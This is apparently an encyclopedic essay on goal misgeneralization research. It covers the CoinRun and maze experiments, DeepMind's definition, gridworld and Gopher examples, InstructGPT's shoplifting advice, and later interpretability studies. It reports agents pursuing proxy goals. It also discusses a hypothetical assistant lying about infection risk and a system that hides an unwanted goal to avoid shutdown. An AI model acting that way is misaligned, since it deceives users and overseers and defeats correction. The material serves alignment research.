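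The formal definition also omits the informal definition's condition that the agent appears to optimize a different reward. Orseau and colleagues describe a system that takes 66 steps to reach a balloon 36 steps away, and their method still classes it as an agent (72.04 against 83.53). If the episode ended after 60 steps, that system would get no reward and would meet the formal definition of goal misgeneralization, even though it had the right goal and pursued it badly. Checking which goals best explain the trajectory could fix this. Shah and colleagues make the related criticism that an agent should count only if it can achieve the intended goal in the new environment.

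One of the paper's authors called the definition "flawed in many ways" in a comment on the forum post *Misgeneralization as a misnomer*. The author points out that an agent may have a model of the world that extends beyond the training environment, so its goal may concern things that the reward function doesn't cover. It is also questionable whether the reward function still has a clear meaning in situations unlike those in training. The author knew of no alternative without similarly large flaws.

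### Is it only spurious correlation?

Machine learning researchers already had terms for a model's reliance on the wrong cue. A spurious correlation is a pattern that holds in the training data but not in general, and shortcut learning is learning to rely on such patterns. In a well-known example, researchers trained an image classifier to tell wolves from huskies, and every wolf picture they used had snow in it. The classifier learned to label any picture with snow as a wolf. The CoinRun agent seems to have relied on the right-hand side of the level in the same way, so it is fair to ask what the term "goal misgeneralization" adds.

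The people who use the term accept much of this. Langosco and colleagues write that goal misgeneralization can resemble image classifiers' use of unreliable features, and that CoinRun and the mazes leave the link between state and reward underspecified. Shah and colleagues go further and reinterpret the wolf classifier as a case of goal misgeneralization, in which the goal is to detect snow. They do the same for a skin cancer classifier that tended to label a lesion malignant when the picture included a ruler. This makes the objection harder to answer, because if goal misgeneralization included every spurious correlation, it would only be a new name for spurious correlation.

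Langosco and colleagues reply that reinforcement learning allows a distinction that image classification doesn't. A classifier that detects snow instead of wolves could be a competent system with the wrong goal, or it could be a system that never learned to recognize wolves, and its outputs don't show which. A mouse that reaches the corner of an unfamiliar maze has shown that it can navigate, even if the corner is the wrong goal. Abdel Sadek and colleagues draw a similar distinction, emphasizing shortcut reward functions rather than shortcut policies. Merely pressing "up" and "right" would be a shortcut policy. The argument is strong for the maze but weaker for CoinRun, where the proxy goal is close to a habit.

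Langosco and colleagues also call goal misgeneralization a natural category with distinct causes and problems. The claim about causes looks doubtful. *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) reproduced the yellow gem result and traced it to the colour channel the agent had learned to use to detect its target. A screen image has separate red, green and blue channels, and the choice among them was arbitrary. The agent had learned an ordinary shortcut, which "it wants yellow things" overstates.

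Langosco and colleagues argue that an incompetent agent can only cause accidents, whereas a competent one can use its abilities to reach arbitrarily bad states. Their experiments don't show this. An agent that runs past the coin gets no reward, the same as one that is stuck, and it does better on average because it often hits the coin by accident. The claim that a wrong goal and lost ability are distinct problems is better supported.

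Shah and colleagues give a clearer example from a 3D world where an agent must visit coloured spheres in the right order. In training, the agent could follow a bot that knew the order. When they replaced this bot with one that visited the spheres in a wrong order, the agent kept following it and collected repeated penalties, though acting at random would usually have earned a reward of 0 or 1. When they instead flipped the agent's view upside down, it got stuck. The researchers had chosen the worst possible order for the bot, so the example shows that a wrong goal can do more harm than incompetence, but not that it usually does.

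Separating the two failures also matters in practice, because a standard remedy for poor generalization can do harm when the goal is wrong. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) illustrates this with an agent that plans, using one model to predict the results of its actions and another to judge how good those results are. Better predictions normally help such an agent in new situations. But if its judgements are systematically biased, better predictions make it more effective at pursuing the wrong thing. The Procgen agents don't have these separate models, so the argument applies to them only loosely.

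## How Cambridge and DeepMind came to use the same name

The CoinRun and maze experiments are older than the term "goal misgeneralization". When Koch and colleagues first published them in a May 2021 preprint, they wrote about "objective robustness", and Krueger had not yet joined the project. The newer term came from Rohin Shah, a DeepMind researcher who had advised them. The team adopted it in the version of their paper for ICML 2022, a machine learning conference, and Shah and DeepMind colleagues used it in the title of their own paper that October. The two papers define the term differently, which affects what counts as an example.

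### Older names for the distinction

A system is robust if it still performs well in situations unlike those it trained on. While writing about mesa-optimizers, Hubinger and three co-authors realized that this definition combines two properties. The idea didn't fit naturally into their paper, so one of them, Vladimir Mikulik, published it separately. *2-D Robustness* (Mikulik, 2019) distinguishes whether a system stays capable in new situations from whether it stays aligned.

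The following year, in the post *Clarifying inner alignment terminology* (2020), Hubinger used "objective robustness" for the general property and kept "inner alignment" for the special case of mesa-optimizers. An agent was "capability robust" if it performed well in new situations on its behavioural objective, the goal its behaviour appears to serve. One reader objected that it was unclear what counts as performing well. The definition is also circular, because if one infers the behavioural objective from everything the agent does, including its mistakes, no agent can ever fail to be capability robust.

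Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, explained inner alignment in terms closer to the present meaning of goal misgeneralization. Training selects a policy that behaves well in training situations, but many policies with different values might do that, and some would do something unwanted in new situations. His explanation doesn't require the policy to search through plans.

### From a research camp to two papers

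An experiment was still missing. In 2021, AI Safety Camp, a programme that brings together new collaborators to try safety research, ran online for four months with six teams. According to the camp's account, *How teams went about their research at AI Safety Camp*, Jack Koch, James Le and Jacob Pfau formed the team that set out to demonstrate objective robustness failures, with Langosco as an outside collaborator. Lee Sharkey, the preprint's fifth author, was on a different team, which was building a tool for looking inside a CoinRun agent. Shah and Hubinger gave guidance throughout the project, according to the preprint.

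jbkjr and Langosco presented the results on the AI Alignment Forum on June 23, 2021, and opened a separate discussion of terminology the same day. They were not fully satisfied with "objective robustness". "Inner misalignment" was the obvious alternative, but many readers would have taken it to mean mesa-optimization, which the experiments did not demonstrate. Shah commented that it was good to have actual examples at last, and liked CoinRun best because the agent so clearly kept its capabilities.

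By then Shah already framed the problem in a way that relied less on goals. On this view, researchers should first get the behaviour they want in training and then ensure that the system behaves acceptably everywhere else. A system's goals matter only because they help predict how its behaviour will generalize. Shah presented this view in a 2021 talk, and the word "misgeneralization" fits it well. The new term also describes the failure itself, whereas "objective robustness" describes a property the failing agent lacks.

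Koch and colleagues still used the old title at ICML in 2021, so the original experiments predate Krueger's Cambridge group. In the ICML 2022 version, Langosco and colleagues thank Shah for proposing "goal misgeneralization" and cite DeepMind's paper, then forthcoming, as the source of the term. They also credit Hubinger, Mikulik, Leike, Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky with earlier discussions of the problem. Laurent Orseau, who tested the formal definition, also worked at DeepMind and joined the project after the conference deadline.

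DeepMind announced its own paper on October 7, 2022, about 17 months after the preprint. The two groups did not work independently, although both papers are dated 2022 and have the same term in their titles. Shah had advised the first project, had supplied the term, and knew the project's results more than a year before publishing. Shah and colleagues cite the earlier experiments and describe their own work as complementing them. A small circle of alignment researchers already knew the idea by 2020, and the camp team produced the first deliberate demonstrations of it.

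The word "parallel" fits the later work better. DeepMind's researchers wrote their own definition, which they said they preferred to the other one, and built new environments. They also retrained CoinRun agents with their own code, averaging over ten training runs and testing on 1,000 episodes. Their CoinRun result is therefore a replication, though not an independent discovery.

### A definition for any learning system

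Langosco and colleagues' formal definition applies to reinforcement learning and compares two explanations of a trajectory, one in terms of goals and one mechanical. Shah and colleagues start more generally, with a function that maps inputs to outputs and a score for how well it does on the training data. Two settings of the function's parameters can both score well in training but give different outputs later, and inductive biases and chance determine which one training produces.

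They then define two terms:

- A model is *capable* of a task in some setting if one can quickly tune it to do the task well there, compared with learning the task from scratch. Tuning might mean rewording a prompt or training on a small amount of extra data.
- A model's behaviour is *consistent with a goal* in some setting if the model already does the corresponding task well there, with no tuning.

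Write $C(Y)$ for the tasks a model is capable of in setting $Y$, and $G(Y)$ for the goals its behaviour is consistent with. Every goal in $G(Y)$ is also in $C(Y)$. If $s$ is the intended goal, then goal misgeneralization occurs in a test setting when

$$s \in C(Y_{\text{test}}), \qquad s \notin G(Y_{\text{test}}), \qquad g \in G(Y_{\text{test}}) \ \text{ for some other goal } g$$

In their examples, the behaviour is consistent with both $s$ and $g$ during training.

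A toy case from their appendix shows how this works without a neural network. An assistant books flights for Alice and learns her taste from her past choices. It gives each flight a score by adding up its cost, its number of stops and whether it flies at night, each multiplied by a weight. Alice's own weights are −1, −5 and −3, so she dislikes all three and dislikes stops most. The assistant searches for any weights that reproduce her choices, and happens to find 1, −5 and 2. In one of the training examples, Alice picked the flight in the top row:

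| Flight | Score with Alice's weights | Score with the assistant's weights |
|---|---|---|
| Non-stop, night, cost 7 | −10 | 9 |
| One stop, night, cost 4 | −12 | 1 |
| One stop, day, cost 8 | −13 | 3 |

Both sets of weights rank Alice's choice first, because the penalty for a stop outweighs everything else. But suppose she next chooses between two non-stop flights, a day flight that costs 4 and a night flight that costs 9. Their scores are −4 and −12 under Alice's weights, but 4 and 11 under the assistant's, so the assistant books the expensive night flight.

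This counts as goal misgeneralization because changing three weights could make the assistant serve Alice well. If she had cared about legroom, which the assistant does not record, no choice of weights would help, and its bad bookings would be a capability generalization failure. Apart from its wider scope, DeepMind's definition mainly adds the requirement that the model could have pursued the intended goal. In CoinRun, running past a coin on a ledge that the agent could never learn to reach quickly would not count as goal misgeneralization.

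The requirement also avoids the circularity in Hubinger's terms, since it measures capability by what tuning can bring out and not by what the model happens to do. (A comment under Mikulik's post had already suggested using training effort as a measure. The commenter proposed inferring the reward function that fits a system's behaviour in new situations, then counting the training steps a fresh system needs to do equally well on it.)

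Shah and colleagues call their definition of capability provisional. It leaves "quickly" undefined, and it has no equivalent of Langosco and colleagues' prior over goals, so it doesn't rule out contrived goals. When choosing examples, Shah and colleagues dealt with this informally by looking for a non-trivial task on which the model scored close to the best possible. They also looked for capabilities that the model visibly kept, which is easier to check than what tuning would achieve. For example, they trained separate monster gridworld agents on longer episodes instead of tuning the agent that had failed.

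It also follows from the definition that goals belong to a model's behaviour in a particular setting, so the same model can have one set of goals in training and another in the test. The definition does not require the model to represent any of these goals internally. This differs from the everyday picture of an agent that has a single wrong goal in every setting.

### Two gridworlds built to produce the failure

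The researchers designed three of their five examples to show goal misgeneralization. One is the monster gridworld, a 14-by-14 board that starts with five apples, five shields and five monsters. The agent gets a reward of 1 for each apple and loses 1 whenever a monster catches it without a shield. If it has a shield, the collision destroys both the shield and the monster. The best policy is to collect shields until the monsters are gone, then collect apples.

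The agent trained on 25-step episodes, in which some monsters almost always remained. In 200-step test episodes, it often destroyed all the monsters early and then kept collecting shields, which were now useless. It collected more shields and fewer apples than an agent trained on 200-step episodes. Training on 100-step episodes was enough to fix this, because those agents also experienced a world without monsters. Once the monsters were gone, they picked up shields about as often as an agent moving at random.

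In training, the agent was sometimes rewarded for eating apples but never for collecting shields, so shields did not stand in for the reward as the cheese in the corner of the maze did. The agent could therefore have learned to tell the two apart, but valuing shields too highly reduced its reward little over 25 steps. In the test, it did not collect only shields, and Shah and colleagues place its behaviour in the middle of a spectrum between the intended goal and the most extreme wrong one. This makes the case less clear than CoinRun, because it is hard to name a simple task that the agent was doing nearly perfectly.

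The researchers did not get even this result at first. The agents avoided the monsters by running around the board and ignored the shields, so the researchers made the monsters faster.

The other gridworld removes the division between training and testing. An agent gets a reward of 1 for each tree it chops on a board of 10 by 10 squares, which has room for at most ten trees. It learns continuously, and nobody ever resets the board. When there are $n$ trees left, and $n$ is below 10, a new tree appears at each step with probability

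$$r = \max\!\left(10^{-6},\ 0.3 \times \frac{\log(1+n)}{\log 11}\right)$$

With nine trees standing, a new one appears about every 3.5 steps. With one tree it takes about 12 steps, and with none it takes about a million. The agent should therefore leave most of the trees alone.

At first the agent was so clumsy that the board usually stayed full, and chopping faster always earned more. As it improved, it cleared the board in most of the 256 copies of its training environment, and then it earned almost no reward for a long period. Eventually the agent learned to stop chopping when only a few trees were left, and it ended up keeping between six and nine, enough for fast regrowth. In other runs the researchers set the minimum regrowth rate to zero, and the agent chopped down the last tree and could never recover.

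An agent that never stops learning can still fail in a new situation, because its training data is only what it has experienced so far, and whatever comes next is a test. Here the agent's own growing skill created the new situation, much as the recommenders in Krueger's earlier study changed their own audiences. Continued learning helped only because the damage was reversible, so a system that keeps learning won't necessarily correct its own mistakes.

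It is less obvious that the agent had a wrong goal. Until it had cleared a board, it had little reason to expect that trees would stop growing back, so one could also say that it wanted a lot of wood over time and did not know what chopping would do. A definition based on behaviour cannot distinguish a wrong goal from a false expectation. The agent loses the same reward in both cases, but the distinction matters for predicting what it will do after it has learned how trees regrow.

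### Redundant questions and a bad guide

The remaining example the researchers engineered involves Gopher, a DeepMind language model with 280 billion parameters. They gave it a prompt with ten worked dialogues in which a computer evaluates expressions such as $j + o - 6$. Each expression had two unknowns, so the computer asked the user for both values before answering. The researchers did not train Gopher on the task, so it had only the prompt to learn from.

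Shah and colleagues then tested Gopher on expressions with zero to three unknowns, using 100 randomly generated prompts for each number, and measured how likely it was to continue with a question or with an answer. Gopher behaved correctly with one unknown and with three, so it had not simply learned to ask two questions. With no unknowns, it still asked a question before answering. Given $6 + 2$, it asked what 6 was, then gave the correct answer once the user had replied "6". The goal that fits this behaviour is to question the user at least once before answering. The text at the start of the prompt described a computer that gives the answer when it knows the values of all the variables, but the ten examples evidently had more influence.

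The capability requirement seems easy to meet here, because adding a worked example without unknowns would probably have stopped the questions. It is less clear whether "goal" is the right word. The computer's first reply was a question in every dialogue in the prompt, and a model that predicts text could reproduce that pattern without valuing information. The definition deliberately ignores this difference. The example therefore shows that the behavioural pattern occurs outside reinforcement learning, but it adds little to the case that language models have goals.

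This example worked almost immediately, but others did not. The researchers guessed that a model that summarized news articles might learn to state facts about the world, and then invent facts when it summarized essays that contained none. The model did sometimes make up facts, but its behaviour looked more strange than purposeful, so they dropped the idea. Because the engineered examples were selected this way, they are not good evidence of how often goal misgeneralization happens.

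The agent that followed an "anti-expert", the bot that visits coloured spheres in the wrong order, is stronger evidence on this point. In *How undesired goals can arise with correct rewards*, Shah, Krakovna and colleagues (2022) say they did not design this behaviour. It came from an earlier DeepMind project on cultural transmission, in which agents learn by watching others. Edward Hughes, who had worked on that project, pointed it out to them. In training, the bot that knew the right order disappeared partway through some episodes, and the agent learned to remember the order and carry on alone. In the test, the anti-expert stayed throughout.

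Surprisingly, the agent kept following the guide even though it received its past reward as an input. At every step it had the information that it was going wrong, but it had never needed to use this to reject a guide, because no guide in training had been wrong. Shah and colleagues picked the published videos of this agent at random, whereas they hand-picked their main CoinRun and monster videos (they also provide random ones).

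Two details make the result slightly less natural than it sounds. Besides learning from its reward, the agent was trained to predict where the bot was relative to itself. This task didn't reward following the bot, but it probably made the bot easy to rely on. Researchers also designed the anti-expert, just as researchers chose to move the coin in CoinRun, although nobody designed the training to produce a wrong goal.

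In each of these cases, training had always included monsters, plentiful trees, at least one unknown, or a reliable guide, and this later changed. Shah and colleagues point out that real systems also train with fixed features, many of which nobody would think to vary. They imagine an assistant that learned before the COVID-19 pandemic to book restaurant tables for Alice and her friends. When she later asks for video calls instead, an assistant whose goal is restaurant meetings might try to talk her out of it, even by lying about the risk of infection.

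Shah and colleagues' most worrying hypothetical is a system that pursues an unwanted goal but knows that people would shut it down if it misbehaved. It would act exactly like a well-behaved system throughout training, so people could not tell the two apart even if they scored their behavior correctly. The argument shows that training could produce either system, but not that it is at all likely to produce the deceptive one. None of the five examples involves a model that hides its goal. Shah and colleagues call for more systematic work, such as measuring what fraction of features fixed during training lead to goal misgeneralization when they change, and whether this depends on scale. They also opened a public spreadsheet to collect more cases.

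### Why InstructGPT is hard to classify

The fifth example, which they label only a possible one, is InstructGPT, a version of OpenAI's language model GPT-3 trained on human preferences to be helpful, truthful and harmless. When a user asked how to steal from a grocery store without getting caught, it gave detailed advice. The original GPT-3 had responded to the same question with a list of other questions, so the preference training had apparently made the model better at doing something its designers did not want. DeepMind took this example from OpenAI's own paper about the model rather than constructing it.

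At first sight, the example looks like a clear case of goal misgeneralization. Most training questions were presumably harmless, and on those, "give an informative answer" and "give an informative answer unless it would do harm" lead to the same behaviour. The model could have learned the simpler goal and then applied it to questions about theft.

But OpenAI had told the labellers who compared answers during training to put helpfulness ahead of truthfulness and harmlessness. If they followed that instruction, they may have preferred a helpful guide to shoplifting over a refusal. The model would then have done what its training rewarded, and the fault would lie in the instructions. That would be reward misspecification, which Shah and colleagues call specification gaming when a system exploits it.

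The classification therefore depends on how the labellers would have scored a polite refusal, a judgement they may never have made. If they would have preferred the refusal to the advice, the model misgeneralized, but if they would have preferred the advice, the specification was wrong. One of InstructGPT's creators guessed that the labels for such answers were noisy, with some labellers favouring the harmful answer and others not. In that case neither description fits well, and Shah and colleagues leave the matter open.

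CoinRun does not have this problem. Its reward function is a few lines of code, and anyone can check that it gives 10 for a coin in the middle of a level, even if no training level had one there. Human feedback provides no such function, only the judgements that particular people made about particular answers and guesses about how they would have judged other answers.

The answer about shoplifting could be an example of either failure, depending on which network one is assessing. The labellers might have preferred a refusal, while the reward model, which was trained to predict their preferences, gave the advice a higher score, perhaps because it had rarely seen a harmful question. In that case, the language model was trained on a wrong reward, but the reward model was trained on correct labels and generalized badly from them.

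This affects what a developer should do. If the model misgeneralized, adding harmful questions to the training data should help, because the labellers would reward refusals. If the instructions were flawed, adding those questions would make the problem worse, because the labellers would reward more harmful answers until someone rewrote the instructions. Shah and colleagues expect such problems to become more difficult to diagnose as systems grow more complicated, because it will be harder to analyse the feedback a model received and to work out what feedback it would have received for behaviour it never tried.

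## Later studies of what such agents learn

When several goals fit an agent's training, Langosco and colleagues could not predict which one it would learn. Their definition of goal misgeneralization also does not cover what happens inside the network. To address these gaps, some later researchers trained hundreds of small agents and compared the agents' choices, while others looked inside a single network.

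### Why the mouse chose the yellow gem

In the colour-or-shape maze, agents trained to reach a yellow line later showed an 89% preference for a yellow gem over a red line. In *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, Karolis Ramanauskas and Özgür Şimşek of the University of Bath found a flaw in that test. The agent sees the maze as an image shrunk to 64 by 64 pixels, so in a large maze each object covers only a few pixels. In a sample of 100 levels, the shrinking erased the line about half the time but the gem only about 20% of the time. This weakens the evidence that the agents preferred colour over shape, because they often had only one object in view.

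They then built a cleaner version with small mazes, pure colours and no dead ends, so that neither object could block the way to the other. Training an agent took about 40 minutes on a graphics processor instead of 40 hours. This let them train over 1,000 agents and test them in over 10 million episodes.

The first 100 agents differed only in their random seed, which determines the network's initial weights and the levels it trains on. Most still preferred the yellow gem to the red line, though several navigated well and had no preference. But when the researchers replaced the red line with a green one, many agents preferred the line. If the original experimenters had used a green line, they might have concluded that agents often care about shape.

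The colour channels explain this. Yellow is full red plus full green, so an agent can find a yellow line through either channel. On a black background, an agent that relies on green can't detect a red line, so it goes to the gem. If the line is green, the agent detects both objects, and the line looks the same in the green channel as the training target. The textured backgrounds in the first experiment contained some colours more than others, which probably explains why red and green lines gave such different results. The two results were much more alike with black backgrounds.

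Ramanauskas and Şimşek checked this by making agents choose between a red line and a green one, which should reveal the channel they use. The agents split about evenly. Their choices accounted for 56% of the variation in how strongly they preferred the yellow gem to the red line, which is good support for the explanation but leaves a lot unexplained. One agent preferred the green line to the red line and the red line to the yellow gem, as if it had also learned something about shape. The researchers also trained 100 agents on a red line, which is visible in only one channel, and expected no misgeneralization. These agents split about evenly between a yellow line and a red gem, and they could not explain why.

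The original effect is real, but "go to the yellow object" doesn't predict what the agents do when the other object is green, and it doesn't describe every agent the same training procedure produces. Rare exceptions also make behaviour harder to predict. Among 512 agents trained to reach a white line, only one competent agent strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line, and a developer who trained 100 agents would probably have missed this behaviour.

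### Predicting goals from a training history

Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, asked whether an agent's training history is enough to predict its goals in new situations. Both work at the University of Cambridge, which Krueger had left by then. They were especially interested in agents trained on one task after another, because developers train the most capable AI systems in several stages.

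The mazes are grids of 8 by 8 squares, and each square has a 20% chance of being a wall. Each maze contains a goal object, which can be black, red or blue and can be a cross, diamond, plus or ring, making 12 possible goals. The agent gets a reward of 1 for reaching the goal and loses 0.1 for each step that doesn't reach it. The episode ends after 200 steps if the agent has not reached the goal.

The researchers trained one agent on each goal for 3 million steps. They then trained copies of each agent for another 3 million steps, each copy on one of the eight red or black goals. They left out blue in the second stage because it would mirror red. This gave 12 agents with one stage of training and 96 with two, or 108 in total. Training more agents in mazes that also contained a distractor, an object that gives no reward, brought the total to 298.

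For the tests, Brown and Young added the color green and two shapes, a circle and a hollow diamond, which made 24 objects and 276 possible pairs. They placed every agent in 100 mazes with each pair and recorded which object it reached first, if either.

#### One score per object

An agent that had trained on a single red cross might behave erratically when it met a green ring and a blue diamond. To find out, the researchers borrowed the Elo system, which rates chess players by their results against each other. Each object gets a score $V$ for each agent, and the scores predict how often the agent will choose object $A$ over object $B$:

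$$P(A \text{ over } B) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{-(V_A - V_B)/400}}$$

An agent chooses $A$ 64% of the time when $A$ leads by 100 points. No set of scores could describe an agent that preferred crosses to rings, rings to diamonds and diamonds to crosses.

Brown and Young fitted the scores to three quarters of each agent's pairs and used them to predict the rest. On average across all agents, the scores correctly predicted the preferred object in 89.73% of the held-out pairs. This excludes near-ties, where the agent's rates of choosing the two objects differed by less than 10 percentage points. The agents therefore had fairly consistent preferences among the objects, most of which they had never encountered, although nothing in the training required this.

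Consistent scores don't show that an agent represents its goals or reasons about them, because a network that responded more strongly to some patterns of pixels than to others could also produce them. But the scores are a useful alternative to naming one proxy goal, because they can record both a strong preference for crosses and a weak one for red things.

#### Which features count, and for how long

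The researchers measured how much an agent valued a feature by averaging its scores for all the objects with that feature. Shape usually counted for more than colour, but not always. An agent trained on a red cross strongly preferred crosses to red things, whereas one trained on a red diamond strongly preferred red things and cared only weakly about diamonds. Crosses had the strongest effect, and black had the weakest, probably because the walls are black too.

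Early goals also persisted. One agent trained on a blue diamond and then on a red cross. Nothing blue or diamond-shaped had earned it a reward for 3 million steps, but its preference for objects with those features was still much stronger than that of an agent trained only on the red cross. Agents trained in two stages generally showed the same pattern.

When the two goals shared a feature, the first goal also limited what the agent learned from the second. An agent that trained on a red diamond and then on a red cross came to value red more, but it valued crosses much less than an agent trained only on the red cross. The agent may have already approached red things, which would have left it less to gain from learning about crosses. In some of these cases, the agent's reward did not dip when its goal changed. The order of the two stages could therefore matter a lot when the goals shared a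 feature, but the researchers saw no strong effect of order when the goals had no feature in common.

A developer who tries to correct a wrong goal by training further on the right one may strengthen the wrong goal instead, if pursuing it already earns most of the reward.

#### Latent policy gradients

Brown and Young then tried to predict all these preferences with a method they call latent policy gradients. The method simulates the training of a tiny model with ten adjustable numbers, the latent variables, instead of training the real network, which has 4.8 million parameters. The latent variables determine a value for each of the ten features, and an object's value $v$ is the sum of the values of its colour and shape. If an object is alone in a maze, the model gives the agent a probability $p = 1/(1+e^{-v})$ of reaching it.

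For each stage of training, the simulation adjusts the ten numbers step by step to increase

$$J = p + \tau\,h(p), \qquad h(p) = -p\ln p - (1-p)\ln(1-p)$$

where $p$ is the probability of reaching that stage's goal. The first term rewards success. The second is largest when $p$ is one half, so it keeps the simulated agent from becoming perfect. The derivative of $J$ with respect to $p$ is $1 - \tau v$, which means that the goal's value settles at $1/\tau$. The researchers' fitted $\tau$ is 0.698, which gives a value of 1.43 and a success probability of 81%.

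Many combinations of feature values would add up to 1.43, and the important question is which one the simulation reaches. That depends on a fitted table of similarities between features. Write $K(a,b)$ for the sum of the similarities between the features of $a$ and those of $b$. Training on a goal $g$ without a distractor then changes the value of a feature $f$ by

$$\Delta v_f = \left(\frac{1}{\tau} - v_g\right)\frac{K(f,g)}{K(g,g)}$$

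The first factor is how far the goal's value still has to rise, and the fraction determines how much of that rise goes to each feature. A feature's similarity to itself acts as its learning speed, which is 8.88 for crosses, 4.52 for red and 3.50 for diamonds. If two features have a negative similarity, training on one lowers the value of the other.

With the published fitted numbers, the rule gives these values for agents trained on a red diamond, a red cross, or one after the other:

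| Training | Red | Diamond | Cross |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −1.11 | −0.65 | −0.27 |
| Red cross | −0.19 | −0.75 | 1.63 |
| Red diamond | 0.67 | 0.76 | −0.71 |
| Red diamond, then red cross | 1.15 | 0.71 | 0.28 |

In the second and fourth rows, the values of red and cross add up to 1.43, so both agents are equally good at reaching a red cross. But the agent in the second row depends almost entirely on shape, and the one in the fourth mostly on colour. The value of diamonds hardly falls in the second stage because that training contains no diamonds. The model predicts that the two-stage agent, if it had to choose, would pick a red diamond over the red cross it had trained on last, by about 55% to 36%.

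#### How good the predictions are

The method has 57 fitted settings, shared by all 298 agents. It identified the preferred object in 87.71% of pairs, again excluding near-ties. The figure fell to 79.03% when the researchers disregarded how often the agent reached neither object. Both figures come from the agents used for the fitting, but overfitting doesn't seem to be a problem. When the researchers held out a quarter of the training histories at a time, the prediction error (the Kullback–Leibler divergence between predicted and observed choices) rose only from 0.151 to 0.153. Predicting that all three outcomes are equally likely gives an error of 0.368.

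A harder test was to fit the settings only to agents with one stage of training and then predict the two-stage agents. The error was 0.185, compared with 0.378 for the uniform guess. This is the best evidence that the method captures something about how goals build up, since its settings came from agents that had never changed goals.

A simpler version of the method that considers only the last training stage identified the preferred object in 77.28% of pairs. A version that includes every stage but ignores their order reached 87.10%, almost as good as the full method. What an agent trained on earlier therefore matters a lot. The order of the stages adds little on average, though it clearly affects some agents.

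The method only partly solves the problem that Langosco and colleagues left open. It predicts a new agent's goals from its training history, but researchers must first train many similar agents to measure how strongly crosses or red things affect them. Brown and Young used one network design, one training algorithm and one kind of maze, and trained each agent with a single random seed. They argue that having many similar training histories partly makes up for the single seed. This is reasonable for the averages, but it helps less with individual agents, given how much preferences varied between seeds in the 2023 experiments.

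#### Colour or shape?

The two studies seem to disagree, since the yellow gem result suggested that agents follow colour rather than shape, and Brown and Young found that they usually follow shape. This is probably partly because shapes were harder to see in the original mazes. In the largest of those, a square is 2 or 3 pixels wide, which leaves little shape to learn, whereas every object in the 2026 mazes occupies a 16-by-16-pixel square. The original result also came from one pair of objects, while the 2026 result is an average over many pairs.

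The 2023 agents also preferred colour less strongly than the gem result implies. For agents trained on a white line, a white gem matched the target in all three colour channels and a yellow line matched it in only two, yet just one competent agent in 512 strongly preferred the gem. According to these studies, what an agent learns depends on how easily it can detect each feature of its target. They don't support a general rule that such networks prefer either colour or shape.

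### Inside the maze network

*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) examines the internals of one of the mouse networks that Langosco and colleagues had trained, because a network's choices alone can't show how it represents its target. Alexander Turner supervised the project. This network was trained on mazes where the cheese was always in the top right 5-by-5 region.

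The researchers first examined about 5,000 mazes in which the paths to the cheese and to the top right corner fork, so the mouse has to choose. It reached the cheese in 71.4% of them. Using three measures of distance, the researchers could correctly predict whether it would reach the cheese in 82.4% of cases. The mouse was more likely to go for cheese that was close in a straight line, even after they accounted for path length. If an agent only maximized discounted reward, path length would be the only distance that mattered.

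The mouse had therefore learned part of the intended goal as well as the proxy. But these two goals don't fully explain its behaviour, because in some mazes it goes to neither the cheese nor the corner. In *Understanding and controlling a maze-solving policy network*, the forum post that first reported the work, the researchers admit that they had expected those two goals and dismissed other behaviour as exceptions.

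About halfway through, the network has turned the image into 128 grids of 16 by 16 numbers, called channels. By looking through them, the researchers found 11 channels with high values wherever the cheese was. To test whether the network used this information, they replaced the numbers in those channels with numbers from a different maze. The mouse's most likely move at the dividing point changed in 40% of 200 mazes when the cheese was in a different place in the second maze, but in only 11% when it was in the same place. The channels thus mainly carry the cheese's position, though the 11% suggests that they carry a little other information too.

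The researchers could also steer the mouse by changing just one of the 32,768 numbers. When they set a value in one cheese channel to 5.5, the mouse often ignored the real cheese and went to the corresponding part of the maze. This worked best for places near the usual route to the top right, and much less well elsewhere.

They measured the effect as the average probability, per step, that the mouse would follow the direct path to a chosen square. In 13-by-13 mazes, this was 0.647 after they edited one channel and 0.695 after they edited all 11. With a probability of 0.647 at every step, a mouse would complete a ten-step direct path only about 1% of the time, although it could also take a wrong turn and still arrive. Moving the actual cheese worked better than any edit, so the network must also track the cheese in ways the researchers did not find.

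In another experiment, the researchers recorded the network's activity with and without cheese in a maze, then subtracted the difference from its activity as the mouse moved. The mouse then mostly ignored the cheese. Adding the difference had no effect. The forum post plausibly suggests that subtraction hides the cheese from the rest of the network, while addition only repeats what the network has already detected. In support of this, the same edit worked in other mazes when the cheese was in about the same place, but usually not otherwise.

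The edits to the cheese channels seem to have changed where the network located the cheese, although Mini and colleagues describe their edits as changing its goals. This let them control the mouse without retraining the network, but it is more like moving a decoy than giving the mouse a different goal. A similar edit for the corner made the mouse more likely to go there, but the reverse edit did not make it less likely to, so the researchers could not remove the proxy goal by reversing the edit.

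### Planning in a Sokoban agent

These findings don't show whether such networks plan, as a mesa-optimizer would, because the mouse could follow the cheese channels by reflex. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) looked for planning in an agent that plays Sokoban, in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*. Thomas Bush and two co-authors were at Cambridge, and Krueger was the last author.

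In Sokoban, the player pushes four boxes onto four targets in a small grid with walls. Boxes can't be pulled, so one wrong push can make a level impossible to solve. The agent has a memory and passes each position through its layers three times before every move. It is "model-free" because its designers gave it neither a model of how its actions change the game nor a procedure for planning. Earlier researchers had found that it solves more levels when given extra time before its first move, which suggests planning but could have other causes.

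Bush and colleagues say that an agent plans if it forms possible sequences of actions, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and lets them influence what it does. They tested for planning in three steps.

1. They trained probes, simple classifiers that read the network's activity. For each square, one probe predicted the direction from which the agent would next step onto it, and another predicted the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it. Either could also answer "never". The probes did far better than similar ones that had only the picture of the board, so the network had evidently computed this information itself.
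2. They watched the predicted routes develop. Routes grew forward from boxes and backward from targets, several at a time. In some levels, a short route appeared first and gave way to a longer one when it turned out to be blocked. When the researchers made the agent wait five steps before moving, the probes' predictions became more accurate.
3. They changed the network's activity to make it represent a different plan. In specially designed levels with a short route and a long one, they added the probes' pattern for "never" along the short route and the pattern for the right direction at the start of the long one. A trial succeeded if the agent solved the level by the long route.

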